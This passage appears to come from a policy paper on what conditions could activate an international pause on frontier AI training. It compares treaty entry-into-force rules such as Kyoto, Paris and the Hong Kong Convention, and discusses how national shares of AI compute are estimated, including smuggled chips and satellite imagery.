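Any condition meant to make a pause safe has to name the United States and China, because they are only months apart in AI development and either could overtake the other if it alone kept training. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, adds the diplomatic reason that they are the two dominant powers and each could bring its allies. According to the paper, this plan would be weaker if AI development spread to more countries or more states drifted away from both powers.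 A named state can also demand concessions in return for its signature.

Naming another state gives it a veto over activation, so each addition should be justified. A reasonable test is whether the pause would become unsafe before the members had time to respond if that state alone stayed out.

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea matter because their firms supply what is needed to make AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Japanese firms supply much of the silicon, chemicals and equipment. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the specialized memory that AI chips need.

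If one of these states stayed out, the danger would grow slowly, because an outsider that bought ASML machines would need years to build a factory and learn to run it. A country that already has chips can start training at once. This is a reason to leave the three suppliers out of the trigger and instead ask them to control exports, with a deadline for joining after the pause begins. In a long pause they would become essential, because members could hardly keep chips away from outsiders without them.

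China might still want Japan and South Korea named. If the United States stopped and they did not, American companies could try to continue training there. Beijing could reasonably ask for assurance against this before it signed, and Washington would be well placed to provide it because both countries are American allies. Naming them would then add less risk of failure than if each state decided independently.

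The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centers, mostly with American chips that need US export licenses. If the United States had joined the pause, it could stop further deliveries, but chips already in the Gulf would stay there. A Gulf government outside the pause could use them itself or rent them to a developer from a member state. Whether that justifies giving the two states a veto depends on how many chips they have when the pause starts. Someone would have to measure that, although a list of named states was supposed to make such measurements unnecessary.

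Any list of required states will also become outdated. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so a country that was unimportant to AI development when diplomats agreed on the list could host large training runs a year later. The CTBT's drafters fixed their list by applying a published criterion on a set date, which kept India from avoiding inclusion but also kept the list from adapting. An AI treaty could name the United States and China permanently and add any state that passes a published level of computing capacity, provided that someone trustworthy measures it.

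### Taiwan

Taiwan is the hardest case, because it makes most of the leading AI chips and cannot join most treaties. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic. The Secretary-General follows the Assembly's practice when acting as depositary for a treaty, and in 2007 refused Taiwan's instrument of ratification for the convention on women's rights.

A list of states that must join can miss a place with the relevant technology. Taiwan had six nuclear power reactors in 1996, but it is not in Annex 2 of the CTBT because the criterion also required membership of the Conference on Disarmament.

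China's signature would not fill the gap. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and might claim that its own ratification covered the island, but it does not control TSMC's factories and could not admit inspectors to them.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) can admit a member without settling whether it is a state. Its founding agreement is open to states and to any "separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its foreign trade. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. China had become a member three weeks earlier, in line with a 1992 understanding that it would join first.

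An AI treaty could similarly admit any customs territory with full autonomy over producing and exporting advanced chips. The order of joining would matter less than in the WTO, because a conditional pause binds nobody until the condition is met. But the treaty would need a depositary other than the UN Secretary-General. The NPT had three depositary governments, and Taiwan deposited its ratification in Washington in 1970.

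The WTO formula lets Taiwan take part only in trade matters, whereas a pause would also regulate military computing and bring in foreign inspectors. Beijing may refuse to treat Taipei as a party to a security agreement. One option is for Taiwan to accept only the articles on making and exporting chips, which are the main reason for including it. Inspections have a nuclear precedent. Although Taiwan is not a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the agency has long inspected its reactors under a 1971 agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

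Naming Taiwan in the activation condition would be a mistake, because it would give Taipei a veto over an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and Beijing would almost certainly reject that. The condition could instead require that inspectors have access to the factories that make most of the world's AI chips, without stating whose territory the factories are on.

### Letting middle powers go first

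Requiring both superpowers to join may mean waiting a long time, given what American officials say about the AI race. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that starts without either of them. Most middle powers cannot win the race, and the paper argues that without a coalition they may have to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins. The paper calls this strategy the "Vassal's Wager".

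The agreement would activate once its signatories together had at least 20% of world economic output and at least 20% of world population. The EU and India would probably be enough, with roughly 21% of output and 23% of population in 2024. Neither the United States nor China could trigger it alone, since the United States has about 4% of the world's people and China falls somewhat short on both measures.

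Once active, the coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of their AI services. If a country outside the verification system continued dangerous research, members would jointly impose penalties, starting with tighter export controls and escalating to sanctions and then full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defense. As membership grew, staying out would do a country more harm, until each superpower could badly damage the other by joining.

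The signatories have little frontier training to give up, so the main risk they face is retaliation. Unlike the other triggers considered here, this one is designed to manage that risk. Its 20% thresholds keep the signatories from provoking a superpower while the coalition is still too weak to influence it.

Export controls work only if the members make something a superpower needs, and a coalition could meet both thresholds without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. A third requirement, that the members include most of the suppliers of chipmaking equipment, would fix that. The United States could also threaten members one at a time with tariffs or the loss of military protection. Collective retaliation helps only if governments trust each other to accept the resulting losses, though the treaty could discourage defection with heavy penalties.

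The nuclear prohibition treaty is a discouraging precedent. Its supporters also went ahead without the great powers, and after nearly six years in force no nuclear-armed state has joined. But the treaty imposes no trade penalties, which the middle-power plan relies on, so its record doesn't show whether they would work.

The plan acknowledges that timing could defeat it. If a superpower believes that superintelligence is near and will bring total victory, it may put up with complete economic isolation. Force would then be the only option left, and few middle powers would attack a nuclear-armed state. *The Closing Window* raises the same doubt about enforcement in general, but suggests that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to act against others.

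The plan also leaves a problem for the first superpower to join. If the United States joined after the coalition had activated, its duties would start at once, even if China were still outside. The coalition's sanctions might eventually bring China in, but a government that fears being overtaken would be reluctant to rely on them. The middle-power treaty could solve this with a second trigger, under which the limits on training would bind the United States and China only when both had joined. Until then, either could join, share information and help enforce the export controls without stopping its own research.

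## Requiring a share of compute or chip production, alone or combined

Malta counts as much as the United States when a condition requires a number of states, but it adds almost nothing to a share of world compute. Requiring a share therefore keeps a group of small states from starting a pause by themselves. It also lets any state with a large enough share block the pause, sometimes including states the drafters did not have in mind. Two climate treaties and one on scrapping ships show how this works.

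| Treaty | Condition | Adopted | Condition met | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including industrialized countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 11 December 1997 | 18 November 2004 | 16 February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | 12 December 2015 | 5 October 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
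| Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling | 15 states with 40% of world merchant tonnage and a minimum recycling volume | 15 May 2009 | 26 June 2023 | 26 June 2025 |

### Kyoto, and how one refusal creates another veto

The Kyoto Protocol committed industrialized countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Article 25 sets the conditions for its entry into force (UN Treaty Collection, *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*). The conference that adopted the protocol published a table of national shares for applying the clause, in a report under the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC). The United States had 36.1% of these countries' emissions, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Germany 7.4%.

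A single state can block a share condition if all the others together fall short of the threshold. With a threshold of T percent, any state holding more than 100 − T percent can do this. Kyoto's threshold was 55%, so a state needed more than 45% to block it alone, and no state had that much.

In 2001, President George W. Bush withdrew US support, and UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* describes Russia's ratification as vital from then on. With a threshold of T percent, once states holding r percent have refused, any remaining state with more than 100 − r − T percent has a veto. The US refusal lowered that cutoff from 45% to 8.9%, with Russia far above it and Japan just below. Australia, with 2.1%, also stayed out until 2007, which lowered the cutoff to 6.8% and made ratification by Japan and Germany necessary too.

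Japan and the European Union ratified the Kyoto Protocol in mid-2002, and by then more than 55 states had joined. At the end of 2003, the industrialized countries that had joined accounted for about 44% of all industrialized countries' emissions, and the protocol's entry into force depended on Russia's ratification.

Ratifying would have required little of Russia. According to Physics Today, it was one of only three countries that had already cut emissions to the level the protocol specified, and the European Union was hinting at visa-free travel and support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization. PBS (2004) reported that in May 2004 President Putin promised to ratify quickly if the EU backed that bid. A state whose participation others need can therefore demand concessions for ratifying, even when the treaty requires little of it.

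Kyoto also shows how the choice of total affects a share requirement. China's ratification in August 2002 counted toward the required number of countries but not toward the required share of emissions, because the table used to calculate shares listed only industrialized countries. That suited a protocol that set no emission limit for China. A pause that measured shares only among states with leading AI developers today would likewise leave out whichever country builds large data centers next.

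### Paris, which no single state could block

The Paris Agreement used the same two numbers but counted the whole world's emissions. In the UNFCCC table for this purpose, China accounted for 20.09% of emissions, the United States 17.89%, the European Union 12.08% and Russia 7.53%. No two of them could block the agreement, and the smallest group that could was China, the United States and Russia, with 45.51% together.

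Like Kyoto, the Paris Agreement met its threshold for the number of parties before its threshold for their share of emissions. On 21 September 2016 it had 60 parties but only 47.76% of emissions, according to IISD (2016), a Canadian institute that reports on environmental talks. Bioenergy International (2016) reported totals of 74 parties and 58.82% two weeks later. The agreement entered into force less than eleven months after its adoption. The head of the climate secretariat, quoted in the UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force* (2016), called this speed unprecedented in recent experience.

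Part of the difference is that Paris was harder to block. If the United States and Russia had both refused, the remaining states would still have held about 75% of the counted emissions. But Paris also asked less of its members. Each country sets its own emissions target, so it has little reason to hold out for better terms. An AI pause can't let each country set its own limits, because it would then no longer be a pause.

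An activation threshold that tolerates refusals would be a defect in a pause. The Paris Agreement could have entered into force without China and the United States, because the other countries accounted for 62% of emissions. It would still have cut some emissions, but a pause that started without those two would stop everyone except the two countries most able to train a dangerous system.

### The Hong Kong Convention, which combined three tests

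The Hong Kong Convention, which regulates the yards that dismantle old ships, takes effect 24 months after three conditions are met. Under Article XVII, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, at least 15 states must join, their merchant fleets must make up at least 40% of world tonnage, and their combined maximum annual recycling volume over the past ten years must equal at least 3% of their own fleets' tonnage.

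The recycling test presumably reassured states with large fleets that enough approved yards would exist for their ships. It also in effect required at least one of the main recycling countries to join, without naming them. Almost all ship recycling takes place in Bangladesh, China, India, Pakistan and Türkiye, according to *Recycling of ships and the Hong Kong Convention* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency. The test-ban negotiators had looked for a criterion of this kind.

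Reaching the thresholds took fourteen years. From 2015, Norway spent about $4 million helping Bangladesh improve its yards and prepare its law. Bangladesh and Liberia both joined on 26 June 2023. Bangladesh added recycling volume, and Liberia, where many ships are registered, added tonnage. The members then had 45.81% of world tonnage and a recycling volume equal to 3.31% of their fleets, according to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023).

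The convention only narrowly met its recycling condition, and it could have missed it because more states joined. The 3% test compares members' recycling with their own tonnage, so each new fleet raises the amount of recycling they need. The IMO's figures imply that members had about 720 million tons of shipping. With the same yards, they would have failed the test above 795 million tons, or roughly half the world fleet. By June 2025, after the Marshall Islands and Pakistan had joined, members had 57.15% of the world fleet, according to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force* (2025). Most of the increase came from the Marshall Islands, another large ship registry. If it had joined before June 2023 and Pakistan had not, the recycling figure would have been about 2.7% and the convention would not have taken effect, even though it would have covered more of the world's shipping.

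A pause could have the same problem if, for example, it required members' chip production to equal a set percentage of their own installed compute. The condition would then be harder to meet if the United States signed. Measuring each quantity as a share of the world total avoids this, since an extra member can only raise the share.

### Who could block a pause

Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI hardware, estimated that in May 2025 the United States housed about 75% of the computing performance in the world's AI clusters and China 15%. If those shares are right and other states hold the remaining 10%, the share of compute required for activation determines which coalitions can start a pause.

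| Threshold | Who can meet it |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | The United States alone, or some groups without it |
| Above 25%, up to 75% | The United States alone, and no group without it |
| Above 75%, up to 85% | The United States with China, or with enough other states |
| Above 85%, up to 90% | The United States and China, and no group without both |
| Above 90% | The United States and China with some other states |

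Any threshold above 25% gives the United States a veto. China gets one only above 85%.

With 75% of capacity, the United States could meet a 60% threshold by ratifying alone, leaving China free to carry on, even if the treaty also required fifty small states to ratify. A threshold of 80% hardly helps, since the United States could reach it with allies that hold another five points. The pause would then cover only a fifth of the capacity outside the United States. If a country holds x percent of capacity and the pause covers s percent, the pause covers (s − x) / (100 − x) of the capacity held by others. For the United States, that is 20% at a threshold of 80%, 60% at 90%, and 80% at 95%.

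These bands depend on very uncertain estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a newer estimate, based on customs and production records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. On those figures, China has a veto only if the threshold is above 90%. But the United States and China together hold 82%, so any threshold high enough to require China would also require other states with more than eight of the remaining 18 points. China's share could also be underestimated. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch's cluster data as lower bounds, because the data include only verified systems. If China held 20%, it would have a veto at any threshold above 80%.

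This is a weak basis for a pause whose safety depends on China's participation, because a ten-point disagreement among analysts could determine whether China has to join.

### What to count

Installed compute, the capacity already in data centers, is the best guide to what a country outside the pause could train if the pause began tomorrow. Much of it is used for other purposes, since Epoch AI finds that the top frontier developers use only part of the world's AI compute. The rest still matters to a pause, because an outside government could reassign chips from running models for customers to training a new one.

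Requiring a share of compute is difficult because the total changes so fast. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. In a report on the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make 23 million more in 2026. One year's chips would then provide more compute than all those installed before, and national shares would depend on who bought them. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This measure gives the United States the most weight, and the Gulf states would gain some as their planned data centers open.

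A drafter also has to decide which country a chip counts toward. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a system's location does not determine who uses it, because people can rent it remotely from other countries. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. The Hong Kong Convention on ships offers a workable precedent, since it credits a ship to the country where it is registered, whoever owns it, and that country has the legal authority to regulate it. A pause agreement could likewise credit a chip to the country that can order it shut down, though two governments might qualify for an American company's chips in Abu Dhabi.

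Chip production measures how fast a country outside the pause could add to its compute. Its effect on the condition depends on which country the drafter credits with each chip. Crediting the designer's country gives most of the weight to the United States, since Epoch expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Crediting the country where the chip is made gives most of the weight to Taiwan, which raises the difficulties of giving Taipei a veto. Korea's share would rise if the measure included memory.

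A country's share also depends on whether the condition counts chips or compute. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES projects that Chinese vendors will ship 2.1 million high-end accelerators in 2026, about 13% of the world market. This is not directly comparable with Epoch's 4%, which compares only Huawei with Nvidia. But much of the gap arises because Huawei's chips are less powerful. Epoch estimates that on paper each delivers about a seventh as much compute as one of Nvidia's. Since China's share is larger when measured in chips, Beijing would have good reason to propose that unit.

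China's share of chip production may also shrink while the chips it already owns remain capable of supporting dangerous AI development. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei, the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. If so, a production threshold would become easier each year to meet without China.

Ordinary trade statistics are little help with either measure. The United States makes roughly a tenth of the world's chips. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), this output and recorded chip imports together account for only half of the chips the country uses. Presumably many of the rest arrive inside servers and other finished goods. The website World Trade Atlas notes that a widely used trade database puts Taiwan's exports under "Other Asia" instead of listing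 Taiwan separately.

Shares of chipmaking equipment change most slowly. Epoch thinks China is unlikely to have its own equivalent of ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, before 2030. Because the Netherlands makes all of these machines, requiring any share of their production would give it a veto, just as naming it in the agreement would. A broader measure of equipment would also give weight to Japan and the United States. But equipment shares are of little use for judging the first month of a pause, for the same reason that the supplier states could be left off a list of required signatories.

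Frontier training compute, the FLOP used to train the leading models, is the measure closest to the activity a pause would stop. The writer Dror Poleg charts it from Epoch's model database, and by August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. But it reflects past training decisions, so a country with large data centers and no leading model would have a share of zero, and one very large training run could change every country's share. The shares also depend partly on convention. Poleg, for example, divides a multinational model's compute equally among the countries involved.

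*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 Continuations blog post, proposes counting electricity instead. The United States and China would limit the gigawatts of data centers they add, and other countries could join. Large data centers are visible from space and give off heat, which makes power easier to check than chips. But a gigawatt of older chips does far less computing than a gigawatt of new ones. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much per megawatt as the previous generation. Counting power would therefore overstate the capacity of countries with less efficient hardware, probably including China. That error might help make China's signature necessary, but it would also misstate how much capacity remained outside the agreement.

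The main reason to consider a combined condition is that no single quantity is a suitable measure for the whole pause. Installed compute is suitable at the start, and chipmaking equipment in later years.

### Three ways to combine conditions

The examples below use Epoch's May 2025 compute figures, rounded population shares, and invented chip production figures, which count each chip where its factory is located.

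| | Compute | Chip production | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 5% | 4% |
| China | 15% | 5% | 17% |
| Taiwan | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| All others | 10% | 5% | 79% |

Let C, M and N stand for the participants' combined shares of compute, chip production and population.

**All conditions required.** Kyoto, Paris and Hong Kong all took this form. For a pause, it might be:

C ≥ 80 and M ≥ 80

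If everyone but the United States joined, M would be 95 but C only 25. The pause would not begin, because a high production score cannot make up for missing compute. If everyone but China joined, C would be 85 and M 95, so the pause would begin. Under this form, a state has a veto if it holds more than 100 − T percent of any one measure. The United States therefore has a veto through compute, and Taiwan has one through production. An extra test can add vetoes but never remove them, and here it gave one to Taiwan but not to China.

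**A weighted sum.** The shares go into one score:

w1·C + w2·M + w3·N ≥ T

The weights add up to 1. Population might go in to give large developing countries a say. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the threshold is 60. If everyone but the United States joined, the score would be

0.5 × 25 + 0.3 × 95 + 0.2 × 96 = 12.5 + 28.5 + 19.2 = 60.2

The pause would begin with three quarters of the world's compute outside it. The formula lets India's population and Taiwan's chip factories make up for the absence of US data centers, even though population does not provide the capacity to train models.

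Raising the threshold to 61 would restore the United States' veto. China contributes only 12.4 points, so it would have a veto only if the threshold were above 87.6, and at that level Taiwan, with 25.5 points, would have one too. The drafters could instead raise each share to the power of its weight and multiply the results, which would penalize a low share more heavily than adding does. The coalition without the United States would then score about 49 instead of 60.2. Setting a minimum for each measure would be simpler, and it would turn the formula back into a list of required conditions plus a required total.

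A weighted sum also adds three weights for negotiators to dispute. Each government can calculate which weights would make its own signature necessary or unnecessary, then offer principled arguments for the ones it prefers.

**A share plus named states.** The treaty lists the states it cannot do without and uses a share for the rest:

the United States and China have joined, and C ≥ 95

On the May 2025 figures, the two countries hold 90% of the total, so the others must supply five of the remaining ten percentage points to reach 95%. On the newer estimates, the two hold 82%, and the others must supply 13 of the remaining 18 points. A revision to the estimates would therefore make the same clause much harder to meet.

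It is better to apply the share only to the other states:

the United States and China have joined, together with states that hold at least half of the compute outside those two

This requires half of the remaining compute on either estimate, which is five points of ten on one and nine of 18 on the other. The pause can start without anyone measuring the American and Chinese stocks, the two figures most likely to cause a dispute. The rule also adapts better than a fixed list, because a third country that came to hold more than half of the remaining compute would gain a veto without an amendment. However, a fast-growing country with 45% of the remainder could still be left out.

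Each of the two named states can still block the pause from taking effect, as Russia could with the Kyoto Protocol. A designer can't remove that veto while a pause remains unsafe unless both join, but can limit it to those two.

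## Measuring each country's share of AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of world AI compute. This is lower than the 15% and 10% used so far for China's share, which also come from Epoch AI. All three figures can be right, because the 15% counts clusters located in China and the 10% counts what China has imported and produced since 2022. Using the ownership figure, China would have a veto only if the threshold were above about 95%.

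### Location, ownership, use and supply

A cloud company in Singapore might own a server full of Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center and rent it to a developer in Shanghai. The compute would count as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use. Import records would attribute it to Malaysia, and production figures would attribute it to Taiwan, where TSMC made the chips.

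Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found similar splits along the whole supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the recorded positions, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's headquarters nor an activity's location is enough to establish that a government controls the activity.

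| What is counted | United States | China | Date | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of clusters | About 75% | 15% | May 2025 | Publicly known clusters, a minority of world capacity |
| Ownership by companies | At least 74% | Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Sales of leading chips, without smuggled ones |
| Imports and production | 72% | About 10% | 2022 to 2026 | Customs records, plus chips China makes |

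The location figures come from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers more than 500 systems. China's ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The US ownership figure is a minimum because it counts only the 71% held by five large companies and the roughly 3% held by Elon Musk's xAI.

No comparable national figures exist for compute use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Adding up these estimates by the developers' nationality would leave out all other users of AI chips.

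Changing the definition triples China's share but hardly affects the American share. The figures also come from different dates, and the American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the import data, puts the American share of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It puts China's share of the number of chips at about 18%, nearly double its share of compute.

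People who cite these figures often misstate what they measure. For example, the bank MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) presents the location estimate as showing that the United States "controls about 75%" of frontier compute. The share the United States controls could easily differ from the share located there, because some of the American clusters in the estimate may serve foreign customers and American companies own many chips abroad.

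If a treaty credits a chip to the country that can order it shut down, the user's location is a poor basis for the activation condition, because a customer's government can't shut down a chip rented abroad. Where both the host state and the owner's home state can order a shutdown, a cautious drafter would count the chip as covered only if both have joined. American-owned chips in Abu Dhabi would remain outside the pause until the United Arab Emirates joined. The Singaporean-owned server in Malaysia would be covered once Malaysia and Singapore joined, even though its customer was Chinese.

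### Estimates from sales and customs records

Nobody has counted the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates the number sold by dividing chip companies' reported revenue by average prices from analysts and the press. It then splits the chips among buyers. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each of them buys.

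Epoch compares the result with what the buyers spend on buildings and equipment. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. Using the same share for 2025 would have implied that Meta spent a smaller fraction of its budget on Nvidia products while it was expanding quickly, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%. Epoch then runs a simulation many times, drawing random values for each uncertain input, and reports the spread of the results.

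Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to trace because Amazon doesn't publish their sales and mostly uses them itself or rents them out. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, two data centers built for the AI company Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, perhaps half of all those Amazon had deployed. That implies a total of about 2.6 million. If the two sites held 40% instead, the total would be about 3.25 million.

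*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips worldwide to named companies. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners collectively, and the last 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents.

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on company disclosures. Firms in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining the processor to its memory, so analysts can use trade data to trace most of them from one place. Epoch AI combines these records with estimates of China's own production in a database last updated on 12 November 2026. But chips often pass through another country where a factory builds them into servers, and customs forms list only the declared destination.

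### Satellite images and the Horinger data center

Satellite images can help measure the AI compute of a country that discloses little. Huawei owns a data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, follows its construction building by building. Analysts estimate how much power a building can use from its cooling equipment, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. To convert that power into compute, they work out which chips Huawei could have installed at the time and how much computing those chips do per watt.

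Analysts also have to judge whether a building is running. In March 2026, one building at Horinger had its cooling towers installed, but no vapor was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch didn't count any compute there. In May, satellite images showed the colored streaks that moving fan blades produce, and cars were parked outside. Epoch then counted the building as operating, which raised its estimate for the campus from 19,000 to 41,000 H100-equivalents. Another building raised the estimate to 81,000 in August.

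The current estimate is that Horinger has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, and Epoch AI puts its capacity at only 7% of that of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The calculation assumes that about 76% of the server space is in use, a rate reported for the surrounding district. If Horinger's true rate were 60%, the campus would have about 64,000 H100-equivalents.

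Satellites work best as a check on large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite evidence that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. The facilities Epoch has located so far hold 15% of the world's AI chips, although it searched only for large facilities.

Every method finally converts different chips into H100-equivalents. The conversion uses a chip's rated speed, which ignores the limits imposed by its memory, network and software. Epoch AI cautions that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not match their performance in practice. The treaty would have to specify the conversion, including the numerical precision at which to compare chips. Otherwise each government could choose the benchmark that suited its hardware.

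### Why the United Arab Emirates can appear to rank second

Epoch AI also lists clusters that companies and governments have only announced. Counting them in national totals can put the United Arab Emirates second in the world, ahead of China. This ranking is based on 23 of the largest planned systems on the list.

| Country | Planned capacity (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.6 |
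| United Arab Emirates | 22.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 |
| India | 1.1 |
| China | None among the 23 |

Nearly all of the Emirati total comes from a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, due for completion in 2030. Epoch credits it with 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as the world had at the end of 2025, and calls this "a very rough estimate". The other 2.5 million are for Stargate UAE, which is part of the same campus, so the table counts them twice.

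The estimate is rough because it is based on a power figure and a guess about which chips will use the power. It assumes that Abu Dhabi will use about 250 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1,000 watts for an actual H100 installation and about 2,100 at Horinger. A gigawatt at Abu Dhabi counts as eight times as much compute as a gigawatt at Horinger, mostly because of an assumption about chips that nobody had yet installed.

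The American total is no more reliable. It includes a Meta campus, also of 20 million H100-equivalents, that Epoch marks as unlikely and describes as a rumor. Without it, the United States would have 16.6 million and the Emirates would rank first. China is missing because analysts know so little about its plans, and Federal Reserve staff left it out of their own chart of planned clusters for the same reason.

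Planned capacity helps in deciding which countries to watch, but an activation condition should count only chips that are installed, or at least delivered. A country outside the pause can't train a model in a data center that hasn't opened when the pause begins.

### Smuggled chips

The largest known gap in the ownership figures is chips smuggled into China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

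The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them in a single case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch reduces that figure because some allegations may be false, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. It guesses from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud that investigators find about a quarter of the total, but the rate could be anywhere from a tenth to four fifths. That guess causes most of the uncertainty.

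The other calculation multiplies the number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by the number each sells in a year. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, though both rely heavily on the same journalists' reporting. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk have overlapping ranges, but the Epoch method borrows from the think tank's, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

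Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

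In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gave a higher figure, reporting that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If those chips drew as much power as H100s, they would amount to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch's range. The total would be higher if some were newer models, but the 1.5 gigawatts may also include chips that arrived in 2026.

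Smuggling explains much of the difference between the ownership and import figures for China. The smuggled chips are Nvidia products that the sales data already include in the world total, under other owners. Counting them as China's instead raises its holdings from 1.12 million to 1.78 million H100-equivalents and its share from 5.5% to 8.8%. Across the 90% range, China's share would be between 7.0% and 13.5%.

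### Rented, stored, Chinese-made, military and old chips

Chinese companies also rent computing capacity abroad, which American rules generally permit. The ownership and smuggling figures don't include it. The rule that counts a chip by its host and owner doesn't assign this capacity to China, and a pause that covered the host could end the rental. A government estimating how far Chinese developers could get today would have to add it.

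A treaty would need a rule for counting chips in storage, and it would have to specify whether chips in Hong Kong, which is part of China but a separate customs territory, count toward China's total. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so this stockpile equals more than half of the compute that Chinese companies had legally bought or made by the end of 2025.

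Chips that China makes for itself don't pass through customs, so analysts estimate how many usable chips the Chinese manufacturer SMIC gets from each silicon wafer. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new compute in China, at least by rated speed, partly because official Nvidia exports paused.

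This gap will probably stay small compared with the world total. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI chip, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't buy that memory abroad. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, Epoch estimates that its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

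Military compute is hard to estimate with any of these methods. Chips that a defense ministry buys through a contractor would appear in the sales figures under the contractor or among the unidentified owners. Satellite images can show a large military data center but not what the chips inside are doing. Counting compute by location doesn't require knowing a cluster's purpose, but it does require access to the cluster, which militaries are the least likely owners to allow.

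Old chips affect national shares less. Cumulative sales figures include chips that have since failed or been scrapped, but *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips more than three years old make up about 6% of all the compute ever sold (1/2.5³), so leaving them out would rarely move a national share by more than a point or two.

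### The error of a measured share

These uncertainties can be combined into one figure for how far a measured share might be from the truth. Let a be the compute of the participants and b the compute of everyone else. The share that the pause covers is

s = a / (a + b)

If the estimate of a is off by a small amount Δa, and that of b by Δb, the share is off by about

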